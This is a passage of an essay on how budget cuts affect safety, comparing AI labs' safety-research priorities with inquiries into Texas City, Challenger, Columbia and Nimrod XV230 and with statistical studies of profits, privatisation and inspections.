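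Leike argues that OpenAI's leaders understood the risk but put products first. They may instead have doubted that safety research on future systems would work. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models fits either explanation, because a company needs those tests to release a product, while research on future systems brings in no revenue soon. Technically competent leaders can also give a serious risk too little attention, as the shuttle manager did by spending more time on the costly parachutes than on the joints.

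Leike's team also faced a difficulty that goodwill could not have removed. OpenAI did not publish a list of experiments that added up to 20 per cent, and probably no one could have written one for a problem the company admitted it did not know how to solve. Even an executive who is a good engineer has little basis for choosing between a product with known demand and an experiment with an unknown result.

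In April, the specialists on Anthropic's security team had the power to direct the whole company's work towards one goal, which took priority over research where necessary. The effort had competent leaders and plenty of engineers, but Anthropic concedes that it missed the tests that outside firms ran on its models, which is where the break-ins happened.

Competition can also lead executives who understand a risk to spend less on it than they think they should. OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to decide on them without knowing whether other companies are as careful, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It wants common standards so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind. Having just slowed down, OpenAI has an interest in rules that slow its rivals, but the problem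 it describes is real. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its new advanced models by six weeks, and says no incident prompted the decision. If competitors use those six weeks to catch up, Anthropic's executives will find the next delay harder to justify, even if they understand the danger.

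## What accident inquiries found about budget cuts

Accident inquiries provide unusually good evidence about safety budgets, because investigators can question the people who cut the budgets and read papers that normally stay secret. Four well-known inquiries partly blamed cuts for the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, and the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. To show that a cut caused an accident, investigators have to identify safety work that the cut stopped and show that this work would probably have prevented the accident. The Texas City investigators came closest to doing both.

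### The refinery without a flare

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's presentation *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), they overfilled a tower and then the blowdown drum, a vessel that catches what the tower releases. Flammable liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

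BP had acquired the refinery by merging with Amoco. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that BP's chief executive, John Browne, then ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries, although much of the equipment at Texas City was in disrepair. The agency's chairwoman, Carolyn Merritt, told Congress that in 1999 BP removed one of the two control-room operators who oversaw the octane unit and the unit next to it (Merritt, 2007). In 2001 it added a third unit, leaving one operator to watch all three. BP also cut training posts by nearly 75 per cent, and its operators were poorly prepared for abnormal situations.

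The most important missing safeguard was a flare, which burns off released gas before it can collect near the ground. Merritt said that replacing the drum with a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. The drum dated from the 1950s, and EHS Today reports that attempts to replace it had failed because of cost.

The investigators also blamed cost-cutting by Amoco in the 1990s, so Browne's order does not explain all of this. In late 2004, BP's refinery executives issued a "challenge" to cut budgets by another 25 per cent in 2005. The explosion came less than three months into that year, so the challenge is better evidence of the executives' priorities than of its cause.

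They had reason to be cautious. The refinery had three fatal accidents in the year before the explosion, according to the NZ Herald. BP's own audits had already identified many of the problems behind it, as Dittrick reports in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (2007).

BP agreed that the accident was preventable but said it did not understand the basis for some of the agency's comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. In EHS Today's *CSB*, BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, and a spokesman pointed out that the company's own accident report had not named funding decisions as a root cause. BP disagreed with parts of the agency's final report but did not elaborate, and it had reason to say little because it faced lawsuits.

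The two sides may have disagreed partly about how far back to look. An investigator could stop at the overfilled tower that made the drum overflow, or go further back to the budget decision that left a single operator watching three units.

### The shuttle's missing safety staff

The cuts before the *Challenger* accident are harder to measure. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA had reduced its safety, reliability and quality assurance staff at headquarters and at the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters. Its chapter on the safety programme gives no figure for the posts lost and mentions no order from Congress or the White House to cut them. After NASA declared the shuttle operational, Marshall did not replace everyone who left its safety offices, and headquarters reorganised its own. The commission thought managers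 had expected routine flights to need less checking, but the shuttle was flying more often, so there was more to check.

The chief engineer at NASA headquarters was responsible for safety throughout the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

*Challenger* broke up because hot gas escaped past the O-rings in a joint of its right booster. NASA found damage or leakage in this type of joint on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, *Challenger*'s last. Nobody in the safety offices put these figures together. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, admitted that his staff had the data and that, arranged properly, it "just jumps off the page at you".

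The commission thought a new leak test was a likely cause of the damage. NASA had doubled the test pressure on these joints, and the higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. Safety staff who noticed that the damage had increased might have found the reason. The commission concluded that the accident might have been avoided if the safety programme had worked properly.

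This assumes someone would have acted on the finding. Vaughan's research suggests that the booster engineers already knew the rings were eroding and had convinced themselves the damage was acceptable, so a chart from the safety office might not have changed their minds. The fault also predated the staff cuts. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the design was faulty from the start and that NASA had rejected its own engineers' judgement that it was unacceptable.

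Several other safety failures would have cost almost nothing to avoid. Since 1982 NASA had classed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, but most of the paperwork on its problems described it as having a backup. Five weeks after the accident, the records still contained this error. Nobody invited a safety engineer to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

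In one case, a safety director himself removed a safeguard. In 1983 Martin Raines, who held that post at the Johnson Space Center, proposed that the offices managing the shuttle's main parts stop reporting most problems to the programme's managers, and the programme agreed. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports for 1984 and 1985 went to those managers. After the accident, Raines said he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive for an operational shuttle. The commission found his decision difficult to understand.

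NASA had also let a panel on crew safety lapse by 1981. The panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, and NASA had intended it only for the period of design and flight tests. The staff reductions and the panel's end both followed from the belief that the shuttle had become routine, so it is hard to say how much of this a larger budget would have prevented.

### Forty per cent in a decade

*Columbia*'s investigators had much better financial records. Foam from the shuttle's external tank broke off and damaged a wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the previous decade. Cowing's *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (2003) reports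 that the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, gave the Senate the same figure.

The size of the fall in shuttle spending depends on the starting year. Spending fell 32 per cent between fiscal 1993 and 2002, using the inflation adjustment in the board's table of NASA's total budget. The larger figure presumably starts earlier, since the board's chart of shuttle spending begins in 1991. Even the smaller fall is more than double the 13 per cent that NASA as a whole lost over the same period.

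The board also published each year's request, appropriation and final spending plan. Adding them up shows where the reductions took place:

| Space shuttle programme, fiscal 1993 to 2002 | Total |
|---|---|
| Presidents' requests | $33,503m |
| Appropriations by Congress | $32,713m |
| NASA's spending plans, after it moved money elsewhere | $32,369m |

Congress provided only 2.4 per cent less than presidents requested, and more than half of the difference came in 1994, when it cancelled a new booster motor. NASA had asked for at least $121 million of the other reductions. The requests fell much more, from $4,128 million for 1993 to $2,978 million for 1998. Most of the cut therefore happened before Congress saw the budget, as LeLoup and Moreland had found at the Department of Agriculture.

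In 1994 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) insisted that NASA pay for any cost overrun on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget, so NASA had few other places to find the money. Between 1997 and 2000 NASA moved about $300 million from the shuttle to the station, partly by asking Congress to make the change. In the later 1990s, OMB and NASA headquarters kept the shuttle's budget roughly level by putting off upgrades and building repairs.

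Congress also strained NASA's budget by directing it to spend money on members' own projects. NASA's administrator complained that about 140 such projects in the bills for 2002 would take $540 million from the agency's existing programmes. But Congress also added money that year for shuttle upgrades and for repairs to the building where NASA assembled the shuttle.

### Who cut the shuttle's workforce

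NASA saved money on the shuttle mainly by employing fewer people. In 1991, before Daniel Goldin became its administrator, it aimed to save 3 to 5 per cent a year for five years, partly because some people thought it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission by adding too many inspections. By 1994 it had cut operating costs by 21 per cent. The National Academy of Public Administration found that NASA had made these first cuts mostly through greater efficiency, without much effect on the programme's content or capabilities.

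The next round of staff cuts was a response to an expected budget gap. In early 1995, NASA thought the shuttle would need $2.5 billion more over five years than OMB was likely to approve. NASA had conducted a review in anticipation of such a gap, which concluded that the agency could remove another 5,900 people without compromising safety. The board calls this just under 13 per cent of the workforce, but its own table shows a fall from 25,346 people in 1995 to 19,476 in 1997, which suggests a cut of 23 per cent.

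| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Of these, at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Of these, at the Kennedy Space Center | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

The people who recommended these cuts understood spaceflight. Goldin had been an aerospace executive, and Christopher Kraft was a veteran of NASA's early missions. In 1995, a committee led by Kraft called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to leave more of its operation to a single contractor. The committee also recommended reducing the safety, reliability and quality assurance organisation "without reducing safety".

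NASA followed the advice to use a single contractor and signed with a new company, United Space Alliance, in 1996. The contract let the company keep 35 per cent of any savings, but it could earn a performance fee only if it met a set of safety conditions.

Several people objected at the time. NASA's safety panel said in May 1995 that the word "mature" suggested a complacency that could lead to serious accidents. In August, José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that a government team and a contractor's team had always checked each other's work, and that NASA could not remove this check without affecting safety. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, resigned over a decision to move its management to Johnson. Kennedy's director, Roy Bridges, later threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his staff.

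In 1994 Goldin complained that whenever he asked for a budget cut, people told him it would affect the shuttle's safety, and he called this "a bunch of crap". Kraft said his committee's savings would have no effect on safety. In September 2001 William Readdy, a senior NASA official, testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. But by then NASA had accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far. In 2000 it stopped them and announced that its human spaceflight centres would hire several hundred people.

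The board described a programme in which fewer NASA employees oversaw more work by contractors, while the space station created pressure to launch on time. It did not connect these figures to the foam through a single missing inspection. In the board's view, NASA again had the weak safety organisation and inadequate concern about faults that had preceded the *Challenger* accident. It traced the *Columbia* accident "in part" to the politics that kept NASA's budget flat. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) told the White House and Congress to accept that their decisions had played a role, but added that NASA's leaders had also contributed by keeping all of the agency's large programmes when they could have dropped one.

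The shuttle was also dangerous before the cuts. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, cited estimates that each flight had a 97 to 99 per cent chance of success. If the figure was 98 per cent, there was an 83 per cent chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights from the return to service to *Columbia*'s last. The cuts may have increased the risk, but one loss in that period is not evidence that they did.

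### The general's twenty per cent

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod aircraft XV230, traced part of the cause to a 1998 government defence review. The aircraft was nearly 40 years old when it caught fire on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. According to BBC News, it had just refuelled in the air when leaking fuel touched a hot air pipe.

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) describes three financial demands on the Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the Ministry of Defence that supported the forces' equipment. A defence review cut the defence budget by 3 per cent over three years and assumed efficiency savings of 3 per cent a year for four years. General Sir Sam Cowan, the organisation's first head, then committed it to reducing the cost of its work by 20 per cent by 2005/06. The demands probably overlapped,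 because one saving could count towards more than one target. If they were completely separate, work that cost £100 at the start had to cost about £69 by the end.

The ministry deducted expected savings from budgets at the start of each year, so a team that could not make those savings had less money for its work.

Cowan told the inquiry that the 20 per cent target "comes entirely from me". He said it could have been 15 or 25 per cent, and that he had based it on his experience of waste in army supplies and on work done for the defence review. He had not assessed the risk of the target as a whole. Haddon-Cave thought the figure owed more to expedience than to analysis, and noted that it matched the shortfall that had built up in the RAF's logistics budget.

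By mid-2002 the organisation had more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives but had cut costs by only 5.6 per cent, against a target of 20 per cent. The ministry asked the consultancy McKinsey how to reach the target on time and accepted its recommendation to cut the organisation's staff by 20 to 40 per cent. Britain was already fighting in Afghanistan and invaded Iraq the following March. The Nimrod's replacement was also delayed, so the old aircraft would have to stay in service beyond 2006.

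### What the Nimrod lost

During these years the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits, and removed a senior officer's post from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety also ceased to exist. In July 1998 one of its teams had warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and was trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In 2002 the logistics organisation's safety director reported that the number of suitably qualified and experienced staff was still falling.

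Haddon-Cave also criticised management for not studying trends in the Nimrod's fuel leaks or the history of failures in its hot air ducts, the two problems that combined to cause the fire. He did not say that the ministry had once done this work and then cut it.

He linked the cuts to the accident mainly through the *safety case*, a document that is supposed to identify an aircraft's hazards and show how its operators control them. The Nimrod's safety case should have identified the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. He concluded that Group Captain George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, and Wing Commander Michael Eagles gave the safety case too little attention because they were preoccupied with savings and reorganisation. Baber said his superiors had not supervised him enough and that he felt "abandoned" when the senior post above him was removed. A former senior RAF officer recalled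 that by 2004, getting promoted required being "on top of your budget".

Haddon-Cave called these pressures a significant cause of the loss, but thought they only partly explained the two officers' failures and did not excuse them. He also blamed BAE Systems, which had drawn up the safety case with the project team. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes his finding that the company bore "substantial responsibility" for a document "riddled with errors". Even with a larger budget, the ministry might have received a poor safety case from BAE and accepted it.

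Cowan said in his defence that the 20 per cent was an "aspirational target", that he had not passed it on as a cut to the Nimrod team or anyone else, and that staff would assess the risk of each change as it arose. He also said he had struggled constantly with the ministry's finance officials for more money. Haddon-Cave rejected the word "aspirational" as naive or even disingenuous, because people below Cowan had treated the target as an order.

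His successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, inherited the target in September 2002. Pledger was a helicopter pilot who said he had not been fully qualified for the job. He had never seen a clear plan for reaching 20 per cent and did not know whether it was possible. Asked why he had not refused, he said an officer in his position had to "salute smartly and get on with it". Haddon-Cave criticised him for not questioning the timetable when the programme was already failing and a war was approaching.

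Some critics think the inquiry blamed the wrong cuts. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a page on a campaign website, claims that Cowan's savings had little or no effect on airworthiness. It says the ministry had already cut the direct airworthiness budget by 28 per cent three times in a row from 1991, which would have left 37 per cent of that budget. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, from the same website, argues that internal audits recorded the decline throughout the 1990s. These claims need checking against the audits. But the 1998 warning shows that the Nimrod force was short of people before Cowan set his target, and the inquiry describes large defence cuts after the Cold War.

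### Lost safeguards and changed priorities

The four cases differ both in who made the cuts and in what the cuts removed:

| | Texas City | *Challenger* | *Columbia* | Nimrod XV230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | 25% of fixed spending | Safety staff, by an unstated number | About 40% of purchasing power in a decade | 20% target, on top of the defence review's savings |
| Who decided | BP's chief executive | NASA managers | White House and NASA, with small cuts by Congress | Ministers, then General Cowan |
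| Safety work lost or not done | Second operator, most trainers, a flare | Study of O-ring damage, reports to programme managers | Cross-checks by NASA's engineers, upgrades | Full audits, Chief Engineer, flight safety inspectors |
| Physical cause | Overfilled drum released fuel, which exploded | Hot gas escaped through a booster joint | Foam damaged the wing | Leaking fuel touched a hot pipe |
| Inquiry's link to the cut | Missing equipment and staff | Nobody noticed the growing damage | Weaker oversight and schedule pressure | Managers distracted from the safety case |

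Texas City provides the strongest evidence because the missing safeguards are specific. An engineer can work out what a flare would have done with the escaping fuel without knowing what BP's managers were thinking. A second operator might also have noticed the rising level in the tower, though this is less certain. But the refinery's owners had declined to buy the flare, so comparing one year's safety budget with the next might not have revealed the problem.

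The argument about the Nimrod depends more on what people paid attention to. Nobody can test whether Baber and Eagles would have read the safety case more carefully without a savings target, although busy officers do neglect things and several witnesses described the pressure they were under. The lost audits are better evidence, because an auditor might have found the errors regardless of what the officers were paying attention to. Most of the *Columbia* findings are also hard to test, except for the loss of the cross-checks that Garcia described.

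The *Challenger* and Nimrod inquiries both criticised a failure to study small faults that kept recurring. This work needs few people and little equipment. Someone with a list of flights could have counted the damaged O-rings in an afternoon. But the work is easy to put off because skipping it has no immediate effect, so a safety team that has lost a few people may stop doing it long before it stops doing scheduled inspections.

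Warnings are weaker evidence than they look in an inquiry's report, because engineers warn that many cuts will harm safety, and inquiries don't collect the warnings that weren't followed by an accident. In three of the cases, people had said before the accident that safety was suffering. For *Challenger*, the recorded warnings were about the O-rings, not the loss of safety staff. Garcia's letter was about checks between two teams at Kennedy and did not predict a foam strike. Goldin's mistake may have been to treat every objection as the usual complaint, even though Garcia had named the particular check that NASA was about to lose.

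Several of the decisions in these cases came from people with experience in the field, so the cases also give little support to the idea that the trouble comes mainly from finance officials who do not understand engineering. OMB did put real pressure on the shuttle, and the Treasury gained from the British defence review. But space veterans recommended cutting NASA's shuttle workforce, a safety director removed the reporting requirement before *Challenger*, and executives in charge of refineries sought the further 25 per cent cut at BP's refineries. Cowan and Pledger were neither aircraft engineers nor accountants.

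The people making the cuts often lacked an assessment of what the cuts would do. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) wanted refineries and chemical plants to be required to evaluate how budget cuts, mergers and staff reductions affect safety. Haddon-Cave thought Cowan should have done such an assessment before announcing his target. Britain's civil nuclear sites had been required to assess organisational changes since April 2000, after incidents at Dounreay, and the Ministry of Defence adopted a similar rule in 2006.

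Assessing a budget cut helps only if reviewers can conclude that the cut is unsafe. NASA studied its shuttle workforce before the cuts of 1996 and 1997, when it already knew it would need the savings. Its reviewers found that it could cut 5,900 people without compromising safety, but by 2000 NASA was hiring again.

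## What statistical studies say about money and accidents

Inquiries like those into Texas City and *Columbia* can show how a budget cut contributed to one accident, but not how often cuts cause accidents, because nobody investigates an organisation that made the same cut and had no accident.

Cuts are common, so investigators will often find one whether or not it contributed to the accident. Suppose three-quarters of the organisations that run hazardous equipment have cut their safety budgets in the past ten years. Four inquiries would all find such a cut about 32 per cent of the time if cuts had no effect on safety, and about 54 per cent of the time if cuts doubled the risk of an accident. Four such findings are therefore weak evidence that cuts cause accidents, and weaker still if someone picked those inquiries because they mention budgets.

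Investigators also know the outcome, which can make an ignored warning look clearer than it did at the time. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Vaughan reduced it by reconstructing NASA's decisions in the order they were made, but she still had no safe organisation to compare with NASA.

Statistical studies can make that comparison because they include organisations that had no accident. Few measure safety budgets, because companies rarely publish them. They usually look at something that ought to affect safety spending, such as profits, a change of owner or the number of inspections.

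### Airline profits and accidents

The economist Nancy Rose asked whether airlines have more accidents after a bad year. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She counted every accident that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft, an average of 1.35 a year for each airline. Her model was:

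*expected accidents = departures × e^(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)*

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident costs money and could itself lower the margin in the year it happens. The other factors included flight length, experience, foreign flights, Alaskan conditions and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

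She estimated *b* at −0.969, which means that a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, this would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from about 15 per cent fewer accidents to slightly more.

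Good managers might both make money and prevent accidents, which would produce this pattern even if money had no effect on safety. Rose therefore also compared each airline with its own average over the years. The effect became larger and more precise, which makes that explanation less likely. Her coefficients imply these changes in accidents for a margin 7.6 points higher:

| Airline's average departures a year | Airlines | Basic model | Each airline against its own average |
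|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | −17% | −21% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −6% | −14% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | 0% | −5% |

Only the 21 and 14 per cent falls are statistically significant, and the accident data are also consistent with an equal effect for airlines of all sizes. Rose found a clearer difference between small and large airlines in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. Large airlines reported more incidents when they made more money. She suggested that large airlines might find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that the federal regulator might watch them more closely.

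Rose had no usable figures for maintenance or training, so she could not show that the less profitable airlines had spent less on safety. Her result fits the view that a shortage of money causes harm, but an airline can have low profits without cutting its safety budget.

A later study by a researcher named Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, he found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident. An airline that has almost reached its target may have the strongest reason to save a little on maintenance, whereas one that has missed it badly gains nothing by doing so. If this is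 right, a modest efficiency target could be more dangerous than a financial crisis.

### Reactors sold to competitive companies

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete in the electricity market. Before the sales, regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Some politicians feared that the new owners would save money by neglecting safety.

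Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called *difference in differences* to test how selling reactors affected emergency shutdowns. For example, if shutdowns fall from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the unsold ones, the method attributes only 0.2 of the 0.5 drop to the sale, because shutdowns fell by 0.3 at the unsold reactors. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale.

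Hausman found that unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Her estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The sold reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

She thinks the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them more. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour. A 30-day shutdown loses $28.8 million in sales, so maintenance that lowers the chance of one by 20 percentage points saves $5.76 million on average. A company might pay $5 million for that maintenance even if it didn't care about safety. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to spend the money.

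Hausman points out that this incentive has limits. It depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe reactor. It may disappear when a reactor is about to close, since the owner has few future profits to protect. And an owner does not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits its liability.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman answered their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether the sales made reactors safer, but neither found that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

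### Railways before and after privatisation

Andrew Evans, whose calculations supported the officials who refused to pay for train protection, also studied whether private ownership made British trains less safe. In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) measured how quickly accident rates fell between 1967 and 1993, extended that trend to 2003, and compared it with the actual rates. He could not compare privatised railways with similar public ones because the government had privatised the whole network.

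| Accidents, 1994 to 2003 | Expected from the trend | Observed | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| Other fatal accidents, such as trains hitting people | 319 | 209 | −110 | 26 |

Evans calls results like these strong evidence that privatisation did not make safety worse. This is convincing for the second row, but the standard error in the first is so large that the figures would fit anything from almost no expected accidents to eight more than the trend predicts. More people died in train accidents than expected, because of the Ladbroke Grove crash.

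The comparison also depends on whether the old trend would have continued under British Rail. Train accidents had been falling by 5 per cent a year, which would have been hard to sustain if the easiest improvements had already been made. But the train protection system that the railways were fitting by 2003 would have prevented accidents under any owner.

Privatisation was also not simply a budget cut. *Are Britain's railways costing too much?* (Smith, 2004) found that the industry's productivity fell sharply after a derailment at Hatfield in 2000, and that an excessive focus on safety might be part of the reason. Governments that reorganised their railways also generally spent much more on safety regulation, according to the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans drafted. Evans's own study therefore tests a profit motive combined with stronger regulation, and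 does not show what would have happened if the government had cut the regulator's budget as well.

American railways are a better example of how a shortage of money can harm safety. Ian Savage, whose work Evans reviews, found that financial trouble in the 1960s led railways to neglect their tracks while they introduced heavier freight cars. Derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply. After Congress let the railways set their own prices in 1980, their finances and their safety both improved. Stronger federal enforcement and public money for level crossings also made the railways safer, so Savage could not attribute the improvement to profits alone.

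Few studies of this kind exist. Evans describes a 2007 review by Egan and colleagues that searched for evidence on privatisation and health across all industries in rich countries. They found 13,359 possibly relevant titles but only 11 studies with usable results, and concluded that much of the debate had taken place "in an empirical void".

### Regulators and their inspectors

A government can also reduce safety work by cutting the budget of the regulator that checks it. The best-studied example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. Its inspectors target dangerous workplaces, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would make inspections look harmful.

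Inspecting workplaces chosen at random avoids this problem. The Conversation's *Why having fewer OSHA inspectors matters* describes a randomised study from 2012 in which inspections reduced injuries leading to compensation claims by about 9 per cent and the cost of those claims by 26 per cent. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Research Synthesis* (2014) graded 27 studies of OSHA's work. The study it rated most useful for current decisions was not randomised, but it also found that planned inspections substantially reduced injuries.

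Even if these results are correct, a small cut in inspections might not noticeably raise the national injury rate. Suppose OSHA inspects 30,000 of a million equally dangerous workplaces, then cuts inspections by 20 per cent. If injuries rise by 10 per cent at the 6,000 workplaces that miss an inspection, the national total rises by only 0.06 per cent. The effect would be larger if inspectors chose the most dangerous workplaces, or if fear of an inspection made other employers careful. An older study, *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries*, estimated that 1 per cent fewer inspections would raise the rate of lost workdays by 0.04 per cent, so a 20 per cent cut would raise it by about 0.8 per cent.

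The researcher Leeth says in Reason's *Will Deregulation Kill Workers?* that slightly changing the number of inspectors probably has little effect. In 2014, American employers paid $91.8 billion for workers' compensation insurance, while OSHA's penalties totaled only $143.5 million. Since accidents raise the cost of insurance, employers have a reason to prevent them even without inspections. As with Hausman's reactors, this incentive works better for frequent injuries than for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

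The recent decline in OSHA inspectors and inspections may provide a larger test. OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026) reports that inspections fell by 20 per cent in 2025. Mehta (2026) notes in *Workplace Safety News* that the injury figures published in January 2026 were low, but those figures cover 2024, so they cannot show the effect of these declines.

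Researchers who measured OSHA's activity by its budget rather than its inspections could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The Center for Public Integrity found that inspections fell by 4.7 per cent between the last three years of Barack Obama's presidency and the first three of Donald Trump's, although Congress was giving OSHA slightly more than the administration requested.

Some evidence also comes from the time regulators spend on a case. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer licensing reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. Regulators presumably spent longer on the more worrying reactors, which would tend to hide any benefit of longer reviews. But reviews can be delayed for many reasons, including opposition from state governments, so extra scrutiny may not explain the better record.

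### Why the results differ

Rose and Savage studied companies that were short of money, whereas Hausman and Evans studied companies that had gained a stronger incentive to make a profit. Both sets of findings can be right, because a company with plenty of money and an expensive reactor to protect may improve maintenance, while one close to bankruptcy postpones it.

The effect also depends on what a cut removes. NASA's first savings on the shuttle in the 1990s came mostly from greater efficiency, but by 2000 the agency had decided that its later staff cuts went too far. A study that averaged the early and later cuts together might find almost no effect and miss the harm done by the later ones.

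Counting small incidents can also mislead. A flare at Texas City would have made an overfilled tower less dangerous but no less likely, so a study that counted overfilled towers would show no benefit from having a flare.

Incident counts also depend on who reports them. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers comply better with reporting rules but did not change how much care they took with safety. If a government abolished such monitoring, reported incidents might fall, and a researcher could mistake this for an improvement in safety.

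### Disasters too rare to count

Counting only disasters avoids these problems but leaves very little data. Suppose 20 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, and a budget cut doubles it. Ten years of records from all of them cover 200 plant-years:

| | Without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disasters in ten years | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of none | 82% | 67% |
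| Chance of one or more | 18% | 33% |

The most likely result is no disaster, whether or not the cut doubled the risk. A researcher who first thought it equally likely that the cut had doubled the risk or had no effect should still, after ten years without a disaster, see a 45 per cent chance that it doubled the risk. A single disaster would raise this only to about 62 per cent. Even a researcher who knew the original risk exactly would need roughly 9,000 plant-years of data, or 450 years from the 20 plants, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the doubling by the usual statistical standard.

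British train accidents show how much one event can matter. Evans (2000), in *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, had already analysed 31 years of accidents when the Ladbroke Grove crash occurred. It was by far the most severe accident in Britain involving modern trains. Since then, fatal accidents have become so rare that an increase in risk could go undetected for years. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, counted twelve consecutive calendar years without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun, and estimated an average of 0.17 such accidents a year. If a budget cut doubled that rate, there would still be an 18 per cent chance of having none in five years.

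There is even less data on AI companies. Five companies over five years provide 25 company-years, an eighth of the records in the plant example. Even if each company's yearly risk of a disaster were 1 in 20 and budget cuts doubled it to 1 in 10, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of seeing no disasters in that time.

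## How much money AI safety work would need

Accident records are too short to show how much AI safety work is enough, so officials have to find a figure some other way. Budgeting for a bridge is easier because a design standard sets the load it must carry, and an engineer can work out how much steel that requires and what it will cost. If the finance department pays for only four-fifths of the steel, everyone can see the shortfall.

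No agreed standard sets how small the chance of missing a dangerous ability must be before a company releases an AI model, so nobody can calculate how many tests are needed. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, call rigorous risk assessment for the most advanced AI an open challenge. They point out that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may show it only in a slightly different setting. If an official cuts a testing programme by a fifth, no one can prove whether the rest is enough.

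People have estimated how much money AI safety work would need by adding up the cost of particular tasks, taking a fixed share of research budgets, or weighing the cost against the lives at risk. Their figures range from tens of millions of dollars a year to trillions, partly because some cover one government unit, while others cover a whole industry's research budgets or a country's entire effort.

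### Adding up the costs

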